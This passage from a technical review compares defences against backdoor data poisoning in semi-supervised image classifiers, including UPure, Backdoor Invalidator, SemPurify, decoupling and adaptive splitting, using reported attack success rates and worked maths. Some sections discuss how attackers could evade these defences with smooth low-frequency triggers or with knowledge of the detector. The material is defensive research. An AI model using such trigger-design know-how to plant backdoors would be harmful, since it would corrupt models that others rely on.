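The self-supervised results are still the most relevant, since the poison is unlabelled and training uses strong augmentation. Only one of the three attacks in the main comparison planted a strong backdoor. It used a frequency trigger on 1% of the images, and ASSET found 97.4% of the poisoned images. The attack's success rate fell from 81.4% to 2.5%, although the paper elsewhere gives the undefended rate as 61.4%. The other two attacks barely worked even without a defence, which may partly explain why the older methods found so little of their poison. ASSET found more than 90% of it, so its detection does not seem to depend on a strong backdoor.

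Pan and colleagues also argue that a perfect detector must exist. The lowest possible error for telling two distributions apart is $\frac{1}{2}(1 - \mathrm{TV})$, where TV is the total variation distance between them. If triggered images never occur naturally, this distance is 1 and the lowest possible error is zero. This does not guarantee that ASSET will find such a detector, especially from a small sample of clean images.

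An attacker who knows how ASSET works can weaken it. Pan and colleagues altered the poisoned images to lower their loss under a detector trained on the same data. When the attacker knew the defender's networks fully, this cut the detection rate for BadNets to 60.6%, and the attack still succeeded 58.3% of the time after the detected images were removed. When the defender used a different network, ASSET found at least 83% of the poison in every attack, and no attack succeeded more than 9% of the time. The attacker in the semi-supervised tests doesn't know the network either, and also lacks the access to the defender's clean images that this attacker had.

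To use ASSET with FixMatch, a defender would first train a model on the poisoned pool, use its outputs for the inner step, and then retrain without the flagged images. This procedure requires no labels, but no one has tested whether it can find 100 poisoned images among 50,000. ASSET worked with 25 poisoned images in supervised learning, where its detector could use the labels, but in the self-supervised tests the attack that succeeded used 500.

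The base set is the other difficulty. Pan and colleagues used 1,000 clean images, ten times as many as the trusted labelled set contains in most FixMatch tests. They report that the size makes little difference, but a hundred images may still be too few to represent ten classes. The defender could collect more images without labelling them, but someone would have to check that none contained a trigger, and a faint pattern over the whole image is easy to miss.

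## Defences built for unlabelled data

A defender can try to make poisoned images harmless without finding them. Two defences designed for semi-supervised learning, UPure and Backdoor Invalidator, do this by treating every unlabelled image as possibly poisoned. UPure changes the images before training. Backdoor Invalidator changes both the images and the way the model learns from them. Both nearly eliminated the backdoors in their published tests, but the strong triggers in those tests consisted mainly of fine detail.

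### Disturbing the finest detail

*Defending Against Repetitive Backdoor Attacks on Semi-supervised Learning* introduces UPure, short for unlabelled data purification. UPure relies on the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of wave patterns. For one colour channel of a CIFAR-10 image, which has 32 by 32 pixels, the sum is

$$x_{ij} = \sum_{u=0}^{31}\sum_{v=0}^{31} c_{uv}\,\cos\frac{(2i+1)u\pi}{64}\,\cos\frac{(2j+1)v\pi}{64}$$

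where $x_{ij}$ is the brightness of the pixel in row $i$ and column $j$, and $c_{uv}$ is the strength of one pattern. Patterns with small $u$ and $v$ vary slowly and carry most of the shapes and shading. Those with large $u$ and $v$ change from one pixel to the next.

UPure changes only the strengths for which $u$ and $v$ are both at least 16, a quarter of the total, and then converts the result back into an image. It can erase these values, replace them with those of a randomly chosen labelled image, or add random noise to them. Afterwards the semi-supervised algorithm trains as usual. With FixMatch on CIFAR-10, the three options gave these results against the whole-image trigger of Shejwalkar and colleagues:

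| Change to fine detail | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Typical change per pixel (scale of 0 to 255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.5% | 92.8% | 0 |
| Erase | 0.7% | 90.5% | 5.7 |
| Replace | 0.0% | 88.9% | 7.5 |
| Add noise | 0.0% | 91.1% | 1.4 |

The last column follows from the signal-to-noise ratios in the paper, which chose noise for its main experiments because it preserved the most accuracy.

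The noise works surprisingly well, given that a change of 1.4 brightness levels is probably too faint to hide a visible trigger. Training with noise in this band may teach the model to pay less attention to the band. Part of the effect may instead come from cutting a patch out of every unlabelled image before training, which the published algorithm also does. Even the weakly augmented copy that receives the pseudo-label is therefore missing a patch. The paper gives no result for noise without this cutout.

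### What the theory proves

The paper justifies UPure with the rate-distortion-perception trade-off from the theory of lossy compression. If $X$ is the original image and $\hat{X}$ the altered one, the trade-off is

$$R(D,P) = \min\, I(X;\hat{X}) \quad \text{such that } \Delta \text{ averages at most } D \text{ and } d \text{ is at most } P$$

Here $I$ is the information that the altered image retains about the original, $\Delta$ measures how much an individual image changes, and $d$ measures how much the altered images as a group differ from natural ones. $R$ is the least information an altered image can retain while $\Delta$ and $d$ stay within their limits. The formula contains no trigger, so a defender cannot use it to determine which part of an image to change.

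The paper argues that retaining less information removes more of a repetitive trigger, but its own figures don't fit this claim well. If the data are normally distributed, the minimum information retained is 1.76 for erasing, 1.43 for replacing and 3.51 for adding noise. Adding noise retains the most information, yet it stopped the backdoor at least as well as the other two methods.

A separate result concerns the trigger directly. Suppose that $n$ high-frequency values each change with probability $q$, and that the trigger fails once at least $\beta$ of them have changed. The probability of failure is then at least

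$$\sum_{L=\beta}^{n} \binom{n}{L} q^L (1-q)^{n-L}$$

With $n = 11$ and $\beta = 6$, this is 1.2% for $q = 0.2$, 50% for $q = 0.5$ and 98.8% for $q = 0.8$. But the argument depends almost entirely on the premise that $\beta$ changes are enough to disable the trigger. Random noise changes practically every value it is added to, so $q$ is 1 and the formula gives a 100% chance of success, however faint the noise.

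The final theorem multiplies this bound by the probability that a cutout covers enough of a small trigger. This probability assumes that the trigger is no larger than the cutout, which is false for a trigger that covers the whole image. The theory explains why disturbing fine detail might work, but the evidence that it does comes from the experiments.

### How well UPure worked

The experiments cover 18 combinations of dataset and algorithm, all with 0.2% poison. Each cell gives the attack success rate before and after UPure, with clean accuracy in brackets:

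| Algorithm | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixMatch | 98.1% → 0.2% (92.7% → 87.6%) | 88.7% → 1.1% (95.9% → 92.3%) | 79.9% → 0.3% (84.9% → 87.5%) | 93.2% → 0.0% (70.5% → 69.0%) |
| ReMixMatch | 83.7% → 29.6% (87.9% → 85.3%) | 50.0% → 2.0% (92.2% → 90.8%) | 74.9% → 1.7% (90.9% → 81.7%) | 94.8% → 0.0% (72.6% → 61.8%) |
| UDA | 98.1% → 0.0% (92.8% → 90.9%) | 97.3% → 0.0% (94.2% → 95.8%) | 96.3% → 0.0% (90.1% → 91.1%) | not run |
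| FixMatch | 97.5% → 0.0% (92.8% → 91.1%) | 98.8% → 0.0% (97.6% → 96.5%) | 99.6% → 0.0% (91.8% → 91.2%) | 99.2% → 0.0% (70.4% → 71.0%) |
| FlexMatch | 97.2% → 0.0% (94.4% → 93.7%) | 98.8% → 0.0% (93.9% → 93.5%) | 99.8% → 0.0% (90.5% → 91.0%) | not run |

The paper's headline result is for FlexMatch on STL-10, where attack success fell from 99.78% to 0%. It fell below 2% in 17 of the 18 combinations. The exception was ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, where it was still 29.6%. ReMixMatch also lost the most accuracy, 10.8 points on CIFAR-100 and 9.2 on STL-10. The paper suggests that the algorithm's adjustment of class frequencies may interfere with the defence. With FixMatch, UPure never lowered accuracy by more than 1.8 points.

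A defender who runs UPure as a precaution may lose more accuracy. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10 images with UPure, FixMatch reached only 88.0% accuracy, three points less than with the poisoned set, and ReMixMatch fell to 77.8%. Poison should not improve accuracy, so FixMatch's three-point gap probably reflects variation between runs or an unstated difference in the set-up.

UPure also reduced the success rate of a fainter trigger on CIFAR-10 from 91.2% to 0.0%, while accuracy fell by 1.5 points. It stayed effective when the share of poisoned data rose to 0.5%.

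The paper compares UPure with DePuD and four repairs of the trained model. One of these is backdoor adversarial unlearning, which trains the model to resist small changes that act like a trigger. The attack success rates for FixMatch were:

| Defence | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 3.6% | 2.2% | 2.5% | 1.1% |
| Fine-pruning | 95.0% | 99.2% | 99.6% | 99.3% |
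| Neural attention distillation | 3.3% | 1.6% | 2.3% | 1.0% |
| Backdoor adversarial unlearning | 97.5% | 99.1% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| DePuD | 94.6% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| UPure | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Fine-tuning did almost as well as UPure, and on CIFAR-10 it preserved slightly more accuracy (92.4%). It clearly beat UPure with ReMixMatch on CIFAR-10, reducing the attack success rate to 1.8%. These results conflict sharply with those of Shejwalkar and colleagues, who found that the attack still succeeded 81.5% of the time after they fine-tuned a FixMatch model.

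The clean data may explain the difference. According to the main text, the repairs used 5% of the labelled data as extra clean data. If that means 5% of CIFAR-10, they used 2,500 images, whereas Shejwalkar and colleagues used 100. But the supplement describes fine-tuning on the algorithm's own labelled training images, so the amount is unclear. It is also odd that fine-pruning failed everywhere, since it includes fine-tuning. UPure's main practical advantage over fine-tuning is that it needs no extra labels.

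### Learning what an image is not

*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* combines three steps in a defence called Backdoor Invalidator. The first is a Gaussian blur, which replaces each pixel with a weighted average of nearby pixels. Unlike UPure, the blur applies to labelled images as well as unlabelled ones.

Early in training, the second step replaces pseudo-labels with complementary labels, which name classes an image does not belong to. The idea is that a model easily learns that a trigger means "horse" but has more difficulty learning to exclude each of the nine other classes separately.

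For each unlabelled image, the algorithm rules out class $j$ with probability

$$a\,(1 - p_j)$$

where $p_j$ is the model's probability for that class on a weakly augmented copy. The factor $a$ is the share of unlabelled images for which the model predicts the same class on weakly and strongly augmented copies. It keeps the number of complementary labels low while the model is still unreliable.

Take a poisoned photograph of a horse early in training, with $a = 0.6$ and some made-up probabilities:

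| Class | Model's probability | Chance of ruling it out |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 0.70 | 18% |
| Deer | 0.20 | 48% |
| Dog | 0.06 | 56% |
| Ship | 0.01 | 59% |

The other six classes share the remaining 0.03, and each has a nearly 60% chance of being ruled out. Suppose the draw rules out dog, ship, frog and truck. The model then receives a strongly augmented copy of the photograph and gives "dog" a probability of 0.15. If it rarely confuses the classes, the loss for "not a dog" is roughly $-\ln(1 - 0.15)$, or 0.16, and the update lowers the probability of "dog". The freed probability can go to horse, deer or any other class not ruled out. The trigger becomes evidence against dogs and ships, but the update does not tie it directly to horses.

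This protection weakens as the model improves. Once "horse" has a probability of 0.97 and $a$ reaches 0.9, the algorithm rules out "horse" only 2.7% of the time and each other class at least 87% of the time. Ruling out all nine others amounts to labelling the image "horse". The method therefore depends on the model learning the real features of horses before it can learn the trigger. In a small experiment that supports this, a model that started from weights trained on clean photographs resisted the attack better than one trained from scratch, especially in the first 100,000 steps.

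The paper proves that complementary labels lead to the same best classifier as ordinary labels if the model can learn the true class probabilities and the matrix relating ordinary to complementary labels is invertible. This guarantee concerns accuracy and does not cover a frog image with a trigger, because clean-label training data contains no such image.

### Mixing in trusted images

In the second stage of training, Backdoor Invalidator blends each confidently classified unlabelled image $x_u$ with a labelled image $x_l$. It blends their labels in the same proportion:

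$$\tilde{x} = \lambda' x_l + (1-\lambda')x_u, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda' y_l + (1-\lambda')\hat{y}_u$$

The weight $\lambda'$ is never below one half, so the trusted image always counts for at least as much as the unlabelled one. If $\lambda'$ is 0.7 and the algorithm blends a poisoned image of a horse with a trusted image of a truck, the target is 70% "truck" and 30% "horse". The blended image still contains the trigger, but the trigger is now paired mostly with "truck".

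Mixing dilutes the link to "horse" without removing it. Suppose the trusted images are spread evenly over ten classes. Over many blends, the target for a poisoned horse image averages $0.3 + 0.7/10 = 0.37$ for "horse" and 0.07 for every other class, a ratio of about five to one. With 100 classes, the averages are 0.307 and 0.007, a ratio of about 44 to one. Mixing should therefore work less well on CIFAR-100, and it did.

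The paper tested each step with FixMatch and the whole-image trigger. The first number in each cell is the attack success rate and the second is clean accuracy:

| Steps used | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.8% / 94.2% | 91.8% / 71.1% |
| Blur | 8.9% / 92.6% | 11.2% / 59.4% |
| Complementary labels | 1.2% / 86.4% | 0.2% / 53.1% |
| Mixing | 26.7% / 93.9% | 53.8% / 70.4% |
| Blur and mixing | 5.7% / 93.1% | 12.4% / 65.9% |
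| Blur and complementary labels | 0.4% / 84.1% | 0.3% / 51.3% |
| All three | 2.5% / 93.4% | 3.2% / 65.4% |

Complementary labels gave the strongest protection of any single step but greatly reduced accuracy. Adding mixing to the other two steps recovered 9.3 points of accuracy on CIFAR-10 but made the backdoor slightly more effective. Mixing may not account for the whole recovery, because the second stage also gradually reintroduces FixMatch's ordinary loss.

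On CIFAR-100, the full defence lowered accuracy from 71.1% to 65.4%. Blur seems to be the main cause. Accuracy was 70.4% with mixing alone, fell to 65.9% when blur was added, and fell only another half point with complementary labels. The paper suggests that blur destroys meaningful detail in such small images. Accuracy did not fall on STL-10, whose images are three times as wide and high.

Blur cut FixMatch's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 28.0 points in the UPure experiments, compared with 1.6 in the other paper. The UPure experiments used 100 labelled images instead of 4,000 and blurred only the unlabelled ones, so the model had to learn from both sharp and blurred images. The two papers may also have used different amounts of blur.

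### Results for Backdoor Invalidator

The paper reports that Backdoor Invalidator reduced the average attack success rate from 84.7% to 1.8%. The paper tested five attacks, but this average seems to cover only the two strong ones, the whole-image trigger and a frequency trigger. Their success rates with FixMatch and FlexMatch average 84.3% before the defence and 1.6% after it. The other three attacks mostly failed without a defence.

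The attack success rate stayed low with two other algorithms, MixMatch and SemiReward. For the whole-image trigger on CIFAR-10, it was 1.1% with MixMatch and 4.3% with SemiReward, but accuracy fell by 4.8 and 3.2 points respectively.

Accuracy under the defence falls when labels are scarce. On CIFAR-10, it was 93.4% with 4,000 labels, 86.4% with 250 and 78.1% with 40. In Sohn and colleagues' experiments on clean data, FixMatch without a defence reached 94.9% with 250 labels and 88.6% with 40. The backdoor's success rate was at most 3.2% in all three defended cases, so the shortage of labels mainly affects accuracy. UPure looks better suited to very small labelled sets because it reached 91.1% with FixMatch using only 100 labels, but neither paper tested the other's defence.

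More poison also weakens Backdoor Invalidator. When half of the target class in CIFAR-10 carried the whole-image trigger, the attack succeeded 7.6% of the time. On CIFAR-100, poisoning the entire unlabelled target class raised the rate to 21.3%. In that case, only the labelled images of the class lack the trigger.

### What a smooth trigger would do

UPure and the blur in Backdoor Invalidator both rely on the trigger being in fine detail. This holds for the attacks they were tested against, but a backdoor trigger does not have to be in fine detail.

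A Gaussian blur with standard deviation $\sigma$ reduces a wave that repeats every $T$ pixels to

$$e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/T^2}$$

of its original strength. With $\sigma = 1$, only 0.7% of a wave that repeats every two pixels remains, but so does 93% of one that repeats every sixteen. UPure leaves slow variation alone by design. It also misses some fine detail, because it changes only patterns that vary quickly both across and down the image.

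Smooth triggers can work when the training images have labels. *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers* (2021) planted backdoors with a trigger that contained no high-frequency detail. Smoothing a random pattern did not work well enough, so the attacker had to design the trigger more carefully. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) also uses low frequencies to make its trigger more robust to filtering and compression.

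Yang and colleagues tested how an attacker could adapt to such filters in supervised learning on CIFAR-10. They first applied each filter to a very fine pattern. They then made the pattern coarser and raised the number of poisoned images from 20 to 100. The last column shows what happened when the attacker also strengthened the trigger at test time:

| Filter | Fine pattern | Coarser pattern | Coarser pattern, stronger at test time |
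|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur ($\sigma = 1$) | 0.7% | 70.8% | 99.8% |
| Erasing high frequencies | 0.7% | 25.3% | 88.4% |

The second filter erased the same quarter of the wave patterns that UPure changes. The coarser pattern recovered much of the attack's success, even though it was still far from smooth. The experiment doesn't separate the pattern's effect from that of the extra poison. It is also closer to UPure's erasing option than to its noise option.

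This change weakens the attack when no filter is used. With only 20 poisoned images, the coarser pattern succeeded 33.9% of the time, compared with 95.7% for the fine one. Natural images contain far more gradual variation than pixel-level contrast, so a faint smooth pattern is harder for a model to detect. In semi-supervised learning, strong augmentation also shifts colours and brightness, which could further hide such a pattern. A smooth trigger might therefore fail even without a defence, but neither the UPure paper nor the Backdoor Invalidator paper tests one.

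If a smooth trigger did work, the defender could not simply extend UPure to low frequencies, because these carry the shapes that the model needs to recognise. UPure's cutout would remain, but a trigger that covers the image should survive it. Complementary labels and mixing are more promising because neither depends on how fine the trigger is. Backdoor Invalidator would then have to rely on those two steps, the one combination missing from its ablation. Complementary labels alone stopped the fine trigger, but the model may learn a smooth one faster or more slowly.

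*Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* argues that its assumptions about triggers do not limit the defence, citing its results against the other three attacks. But those attacks had success rates of at most 35.8% without the defence, so stopping them is weak evidence that it would stop a strong smooth trigger. Neither paper tested an attacker who knows the defence and adapts to it. The near-zero attack success rates they report therefore apply to existing attacks and may not hold for new ones.

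### Redrawing the image

Later purification methods remove more than fine detail and then use a generative model to restore what was lost. *SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to images at test time. An image-tagging model first describes the image in words, such as "church" and "tower", and in a more detailed numerical form. SemPurify then blurs the image, and a text-to-image model redraws it from the blurred version, using the description as a guide. The defender needs neither the training data nor access to the classifier's weights.

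Yu and colleagues tested SemPurify on classifiers with 5% poison in their training data. The figures are averages over five attacks:

| Dataset | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 99.9% → 1.2% | 89.4% → 86.3% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | 99.8% → 2.4% | 98.1% → 90.8% |
| Imagenette (larger photographs) | 89.9% → 3.2% | 86.2% → 83.7% |

The attacks included blending a cartoon into the image and slightly warping the whole picture, and neither trigger consists only of fine detail. On CIFAR-10 their success rates fell to 2.4% and 1.4%. After restoration, the classifier still gave 85.0% of the triggered CIFAR-10 images their correct class. This is better evidence of protection against coarse triggers than either semi-supervised defence offers, although Yu and colleagues did not test an attacker who adapts to SemPurify.

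They also did not test the method on unlabelled training data. It needs no labels, so in principle a defender could use it to redraw the whole pool before training. They measured 0.51 seconds per image on larger photographs, and at that speed 50,000 images would take about seven hours. DataElixir, an earlier purification method that can also clean training sets, would take almost nine days at the 15.3 seconds per image they measured for its test-time version.

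Cleaning a training set is harder than purifying inputs at test time, when SemPurify only has to disturb the trigger enough that it no longer activates an existing backdoor. If any trace of the trigger survives in the same form across 100 horse images in an unlabelled pool, it could become a new trigger, and the model would have hundreds of thousands of training steps in which to learn it.

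## Semi-supervised learning used as a defence against poisoned labels

UPure, Backdoor Invalidator and SemPurify try to destroy the trigger, while several defences for labelled data target the labels. These defences sort the training images into trustworthy and suspicious ones, discard only the labels of the suspicious images, and then train on both groups with semi-supervised learning. In published tests this often removes nearly all of the backdoor. However, the attacks of Shejwalkar and colleagues use semi-supervised learning to implant a backdoor.

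### Why removing a label might help

The case for these defences rests on three premises:

1. The model learns the backdoor from a false label, which ties the trigger to the target class.
2. Once the defender removes that label, nothing in the training data ties the two together.
3. The model can then work out the image's correct label and learn from it.

Suppose the target class is "ship", and the attacker adds a trigger to an image of a cat and labels it "ship". All three premises can hold in this case. Without its label, the image is a cat with an odd mark on it, and a model that recognises cats will label it "cat". Feng and Li observed that semi-supervised training sorted such images into their true classes.

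An attacker can also add the trigger to an image of a ship that is correctly labelled "ship", so the backdoor doesn't depend on a false label. If the defender removes the label, the model classifies the image as a ship and assigns the same label again. By training on this image, the model can learn to associate the trigger with "ship".

The argument also assumes that the model assigning the new labels has no backdoor yet. If it has one, it will label the stamped cat "ship" again:

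| Image | Attacker's label | New label from a clean model | New label from a backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stamped cat | Ship | Cat | Ship |
| Stamped ship | Ship | Ship | Ship |

Removing the label from a cat image stamped with the backdoor trigger helps only if a clean model relabels it. The defences differ mainly in how they try to obtain such a model.

### Decoupling-based defence

Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, split training into three stages:

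1. Remove all the labels and train most of the network with SimCLR, a self-supervised method that relies on strong augmentation.
2. Freeze that part, train the final layers on all the images with their original labels, and rank the images by loss.
3. Keep the labels of the half with the lowest loss, remove the rest, and train the whole network with MixMatch.

No label can influence the features learned in the first stage, so the network represents a stamped cat much like any other cat. When the final layers then meet it with the label "ship", the label looks like a mistake. To make such mistakes stand out, the ranking uses the symmetric cross-entropy,

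$$\ell = -\alpha \ln p_y + \beta\, C\,(1 - p_y)$$

where $p_y$ is the probability that the model gives to the supplied label, and $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $C$ are constants. Suppose the model gives the stamped cat's label "ship" a probability of 0.02, and a clean cat's label "cat" 0.90. The factor $1-p_y$ is then 0.98 for the stamped cat and 0.10 for the clean one, so the stamped cat probably loses its label. A stamped ship could also score 0.90 for "ship", in which case it would keep its label. Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, later found that the second term separates poisoned from clean images better on its own than the full sum does.

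Huang and colleagues also tested what happens when parts of the method are missing. The table gives attack success on CIFAR-10, with clean accuracy in brackets. The first three attacks are dirty-label and the last is clean-label:

| Training | BadNets | Blended cartoon | Warped image (WaNet) | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% (94.9%) | 98.3% (94.1%) | 98.6% (94.3%) | 99.2% (94.8%) |
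| First two stages only | 5.1% (82.3%) | 6.2% (82.3%) | 7.1% (81.2%) | 5.4% (81.8%) |
| All three, but with features learned from labels | 100% (93.7%) | 99.9% (93.5%) | 98.4% (81.9%) | 98.5% (90.7%) |
| All three | 1.0% (92.4%) | 1.7% (92.2%) | 0.4% (91.2%) | 0.3% (91.5%) |

Most of the protection is in place before the defender permanently removes any labels. After the first two stages, attack success is only 5% to 7%, even though the final layers have trained on every false label in the dataset. The final semi-supervised stage lowers attack success slightly further and restores about ten percentage points of accuracy. When the features came from ordinary supervised training, the same stage barely weakened the backdoor.

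Most of the protection comes from the self-supervised features. Huang and colleagues attribute this to strong augmentation, which damages the trigger so that the network cannot learn to represent it. That explanation is plausible for the small square used in the BadNets and label-consistent attacks, but less reassuring for a trigger designed to survive augmentation. In self-supervised tests by Pan and colleagues, a frequency trigger produced a strong backdoor although the poisoned samples were unlabelled.

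### Adaptive splitting

Gao, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Backdoor Defense via Adaptively Splitting Poisoned Dataset*, skip the self-supervised stage and start from a few trusted images instead, ten per class. Every other label is under suspicion until the model has reason to accept it. On CIFAR-10 the method runs for 120 epochs of MixMatch, during which the labelled pool grows in three stages:

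1. For the first 60 epochs, the pool starts with the 100 trusted images and gains ten more per class every five epochs. The method picks the images with the lowest loss in each class.
2. For the next 30 epochs, it consists of the half of the dataset with the lowest loss, whatever the class.
3. For the last 30 epochs, the method chooses images by how little their loss falls in a short trial of supervised training.

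The trial is there because some clean images are hard to learn. An oddly posed cat may have as high a loss as a stamped cat labelled "ship", so a ranking by loss would leave both without labels. The method therefore copies the model, trains the copy for one epoch on the whole dataset with its original labels, and calculates

$$\ell(x, y; \theta) - \ell(x, y; \theta')$$

where $\theta$ are the model's weights and $\theta'$ those of the copy. A trigger is easy to learn, so the stamped cat's loss might fall from 6.0 to 0.1, while the odd cat's falls only from 6.0 to 4.5 (made-up numbers). The odd cat gets its label back and the stamped one doesn't. The method then throws the copy away, since it may have learned the backdoor. Without this stage, clean accuracy reached only about 80%.

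Training took 2.8 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 12.7 for decoupling. The method also worked with UDA and ReMixMatch in place of MixMatch.

The defence's weak point is its trusted set. In Gao, Bai and colleagues' tests with only ten trusted images in total, attack success was above 99% for the blended and warped triggers. With 50, it was at most 10.4%. Up to three poisoned images in a trusted set of 100 did little harm, but with four, the blended trigger succeeded 99.9% of the time and a clean-label attack 98.9%. A few poisoned images can evidently let in more, because the images already in the pool determine which ones join it next. The defence also failed when the pool grew too fast and took in many poisoned images, especially against the warped trigger and the clean-label attack.

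The trusted images need not come from the same dataset. When the defence used 100 clean images from ImageNet (a large collection of photographs) and an extra round of preliminary training, the attack success rate on CIFAR-10 was at most 3.5%.

### Relabelling with a model that has a backdoor

Self-training makes it easy to see what happens without a clean model to assign the labels. A teacher model trained on the labelled images labels the unlabelled ones, a student learns from the most confident of these labels, and the student then becomes the next teacher. Pal, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding How Self-training Tolerates Data Backdoor Poisoning*, started from a teacher that already had a backdoor with 100% attack success. They had trained it on a fifth of CIFAR-10, with dirty-label poison in 10% of those images. They then ran self-training without using the original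 labels again:

| Unlabelled data | Images the teacher relabels | Attack success | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Unlabelled only | 0.8% | 80.1% |
| 10% poisoned | Unlabelled only | 100% | 72.2% |
| Clean | Labelled and unlabelled | 99.98% | 81.3% |
| 10% poisoned | Labelled and unlabelled | 99.98% | 76.5% |

The backdoor almost disappeared when the student trained only on clean images, because none of them contained the trigger. In the other three cases, the data included images stamped with the trigger. The teacher most likely assigned these to the target class, effectively restoring the attacker's false labels after they had been removed.

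Pal and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing the teacher a heavily altered copy of each labelled image, cropped to half its size and flipped upside down. The trigger is then less likely to determine the label. Unlabelled images did not get this treatment, because it would have cost too much accuracy. The "before" figures are for the original teacher:

| Attack | Poison in the unlabelled data | Attack success, before → after | Clean accuracy, before → after |
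|---|---|---|---|
| Dirty-label, grey patch | 10% of all images | 100% → 75.0% | 81.7% → 70.5% |
| Dirty-label, colour patch | 10% of all images | 100% → 50.9% | 81.5% → 70.4% |
| Dirty-label, grey patch | 1% of all images | 100% → 2.4% | 81.7% → 73.4% |
| Dirty-label, colour patch | 1% of all images | 100% → 5.0% | 81.5% → 71.5% |
| Clean-label, grey patch | 25% of the target class | 99.6% → 44.9% | 82.5% → 73.4% |

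The augmentation helped most when the unlabelled data contained little dirty-label poison. With all of CIFAR-10 as labelled data and 500,000 other unlabelled images, attack success fell to about 14% for the dirty-label attacks and 20.6% for the clean-label one, but accuracy fell by about ten points. Pal and colleagues also tried a version that takes its first labels from clusters of SimCLR features. It cut the success of the grey dirty-label patch to 0.9%, with 72.0% accuracy, which agrees with Huang and colleagues' findings on self-supervised features.

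Another option is to clean the model before it relabels anything. *From Toxic to Trustworthy* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) starts with a backdoored model and a clean labelled set of 5% of the training data. The method attaches extra classifiers to the network's shallower layers and trains them, together with the network, to agree with its deepest part. It then removes the labels from the poisoned training data and continues with a procedure like FixMatch.

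The order of the two stages matters. Across five dirty-label attacks on CIFAR-10, the distillation stage reduced average attack success from 97.0% to 4.5%, and the semi-supervised stage then reduced it to 1.9%. When Zhang and colleagues left out distillation, attack success was 23.3% for BadNets, 99.9% for a blended trigger and 99.4% for a trigger whose position depends on the dataset's features.

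Zhang and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned images in the unlabelled data from 0% to 75%. After distillation, attack success never exceeded 1.3% at any share for BadNets, the blended trigger or a low-frequency trigger. They suggest that the cleaned model either treats the poisoned images as normal data or is too unsure of them to use them. The first explanation is what we would expect from the argument for removing labels. A cleaned model labels cats carrying the trigger as cats and dogs carrying it as dogs, so additional poisoned images give it no reason to associate the trigger with ships.

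### Suppressing the target class

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2023) recognise in *The Victim and The Beneficiary* that the model may still have a backdoor when it relabels the suspicious images, so relabelling could strengthen the backdoor. Their defence trains two networks. The Victim trains on the images it classifies most confidently. These are mostly poisoned, because a network learns a trigger faster than natural features, so the Victim specialises in the trigger. The Beneficiary, the model the defender will use, first trains on the remaining images. During this stage, augmentation blends the part of each image that most affects the network with the same part of another image.

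In the semi-supervised stage, the Beneficiary gives each suspicious image a pseudo-label $\hat{y}$, and the Victim's prediction $p_V(x)$ is subtracted from it:

$$y' = \operatorname{clip}\big(\hat{y} - p_V(x),\, 0,\, 1\big)$$

Clipping keeps each value between 0 and 1. If the Beneficiary wrongly labels a stamped cat "ship" and the Victim gives "ship" a probability of 0.95, the label's weight falls to 0.05. The Victim is poor at recognising ordinary animals, so it might give "cat" a probability of only 0.10 for a clean cat, and that label would keep a weight of 0.90.

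An ablation on CIFAR-10 shows semi-supervised learning helping against some attacks and doing slight harm against others:

| Training of the Beneficiary | BadNets | WaNet | Trigger that varies by image | Label-consistent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the semi-supervised stage | 0.4% | 25.2% | 50.0% | 2.1% |
| Ordinary semi-supervised stage | 1.2% | 1.2% | 28.8% | 3.3% |
| With suppression of suspicious labels | 1.0% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 1.1% |

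Zhu and colleagues attribute the small increases to poisoned images that received the target label again. Suppression lowered attack success in all four cases.

Suppression could also work on a correctly labelled ship image stamped with the trigger, because it depends on how the Victim responds to the trigger, not on whether the label is false. If the Victim assigns "ship" a probability of 0.95 for that image, suppression almost removes the correct label and the model learns little from it. This makes the method the most promising of the group against clean-label poison. However, the Victim learned the trigger from supplied labels. With an unlabelled pool, it would have to rely on pseudo-labels, which link the trigger to the target class only later in training.

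### Dirty-label and clean-label results

The table gives averages over each paper's own CIFAR-10 tests. Each cell shows attack success before and after the defence, with clean accuracy in brackets:

| Defence | Dirty-label attacks | Clean-label attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupling | 99.0% → 1.0% (94.5% → 91.9%) | 99.3% → 0.2% (94.9% → 90.6%) |
| Adaptive splitting | 99.3% → 1.2% (94.1% → 93.4%) | 99.9% → 0.9% (94.4% → 93.1%) |
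| Victim and Beneficiary | 97.7% → 0.7% (94.5% → 94.1%) | 85.5% → 0.6% (95.0% → 94.1%) |
| *From Toxic to Trustworthy* | 97.0% → 1.9% (90.8% → 95.2%) | Not tested |

In tests, decoupling and adaptive splitting appeared to stop clean-label poison as easily as poison with false labels, but the only clean-label attack tested was the label-consistent attack of Turner and colleagues, which distorts the images before stamping the trigger on them. A clean model may have trouble recognising a distorted ship, so the image's correct label can look false and the image can end up among the suspicious ones. If the model then labels the image as something else, the trigger loses its link to "ship". The correct label of an undistorted ship would not look false in this way. The trigger in these tests was also a small patch, which strong augmentation tends to cover.

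Later tests of decoupling gave much less consistent results. Gao, Bai and colleagues measured a 0.1% success rate for the label-consistent attack, but Zhao and Wressnegger measured 100% with two different networks. Zhu and colleagues measured 91.1% with mildly distorted images and 14.9% with strongly distorted ones. Their results fit the idea that distortion makes this attack easier to stop, although Huang and colleagues found almost no difference between the two strengths of distortion.

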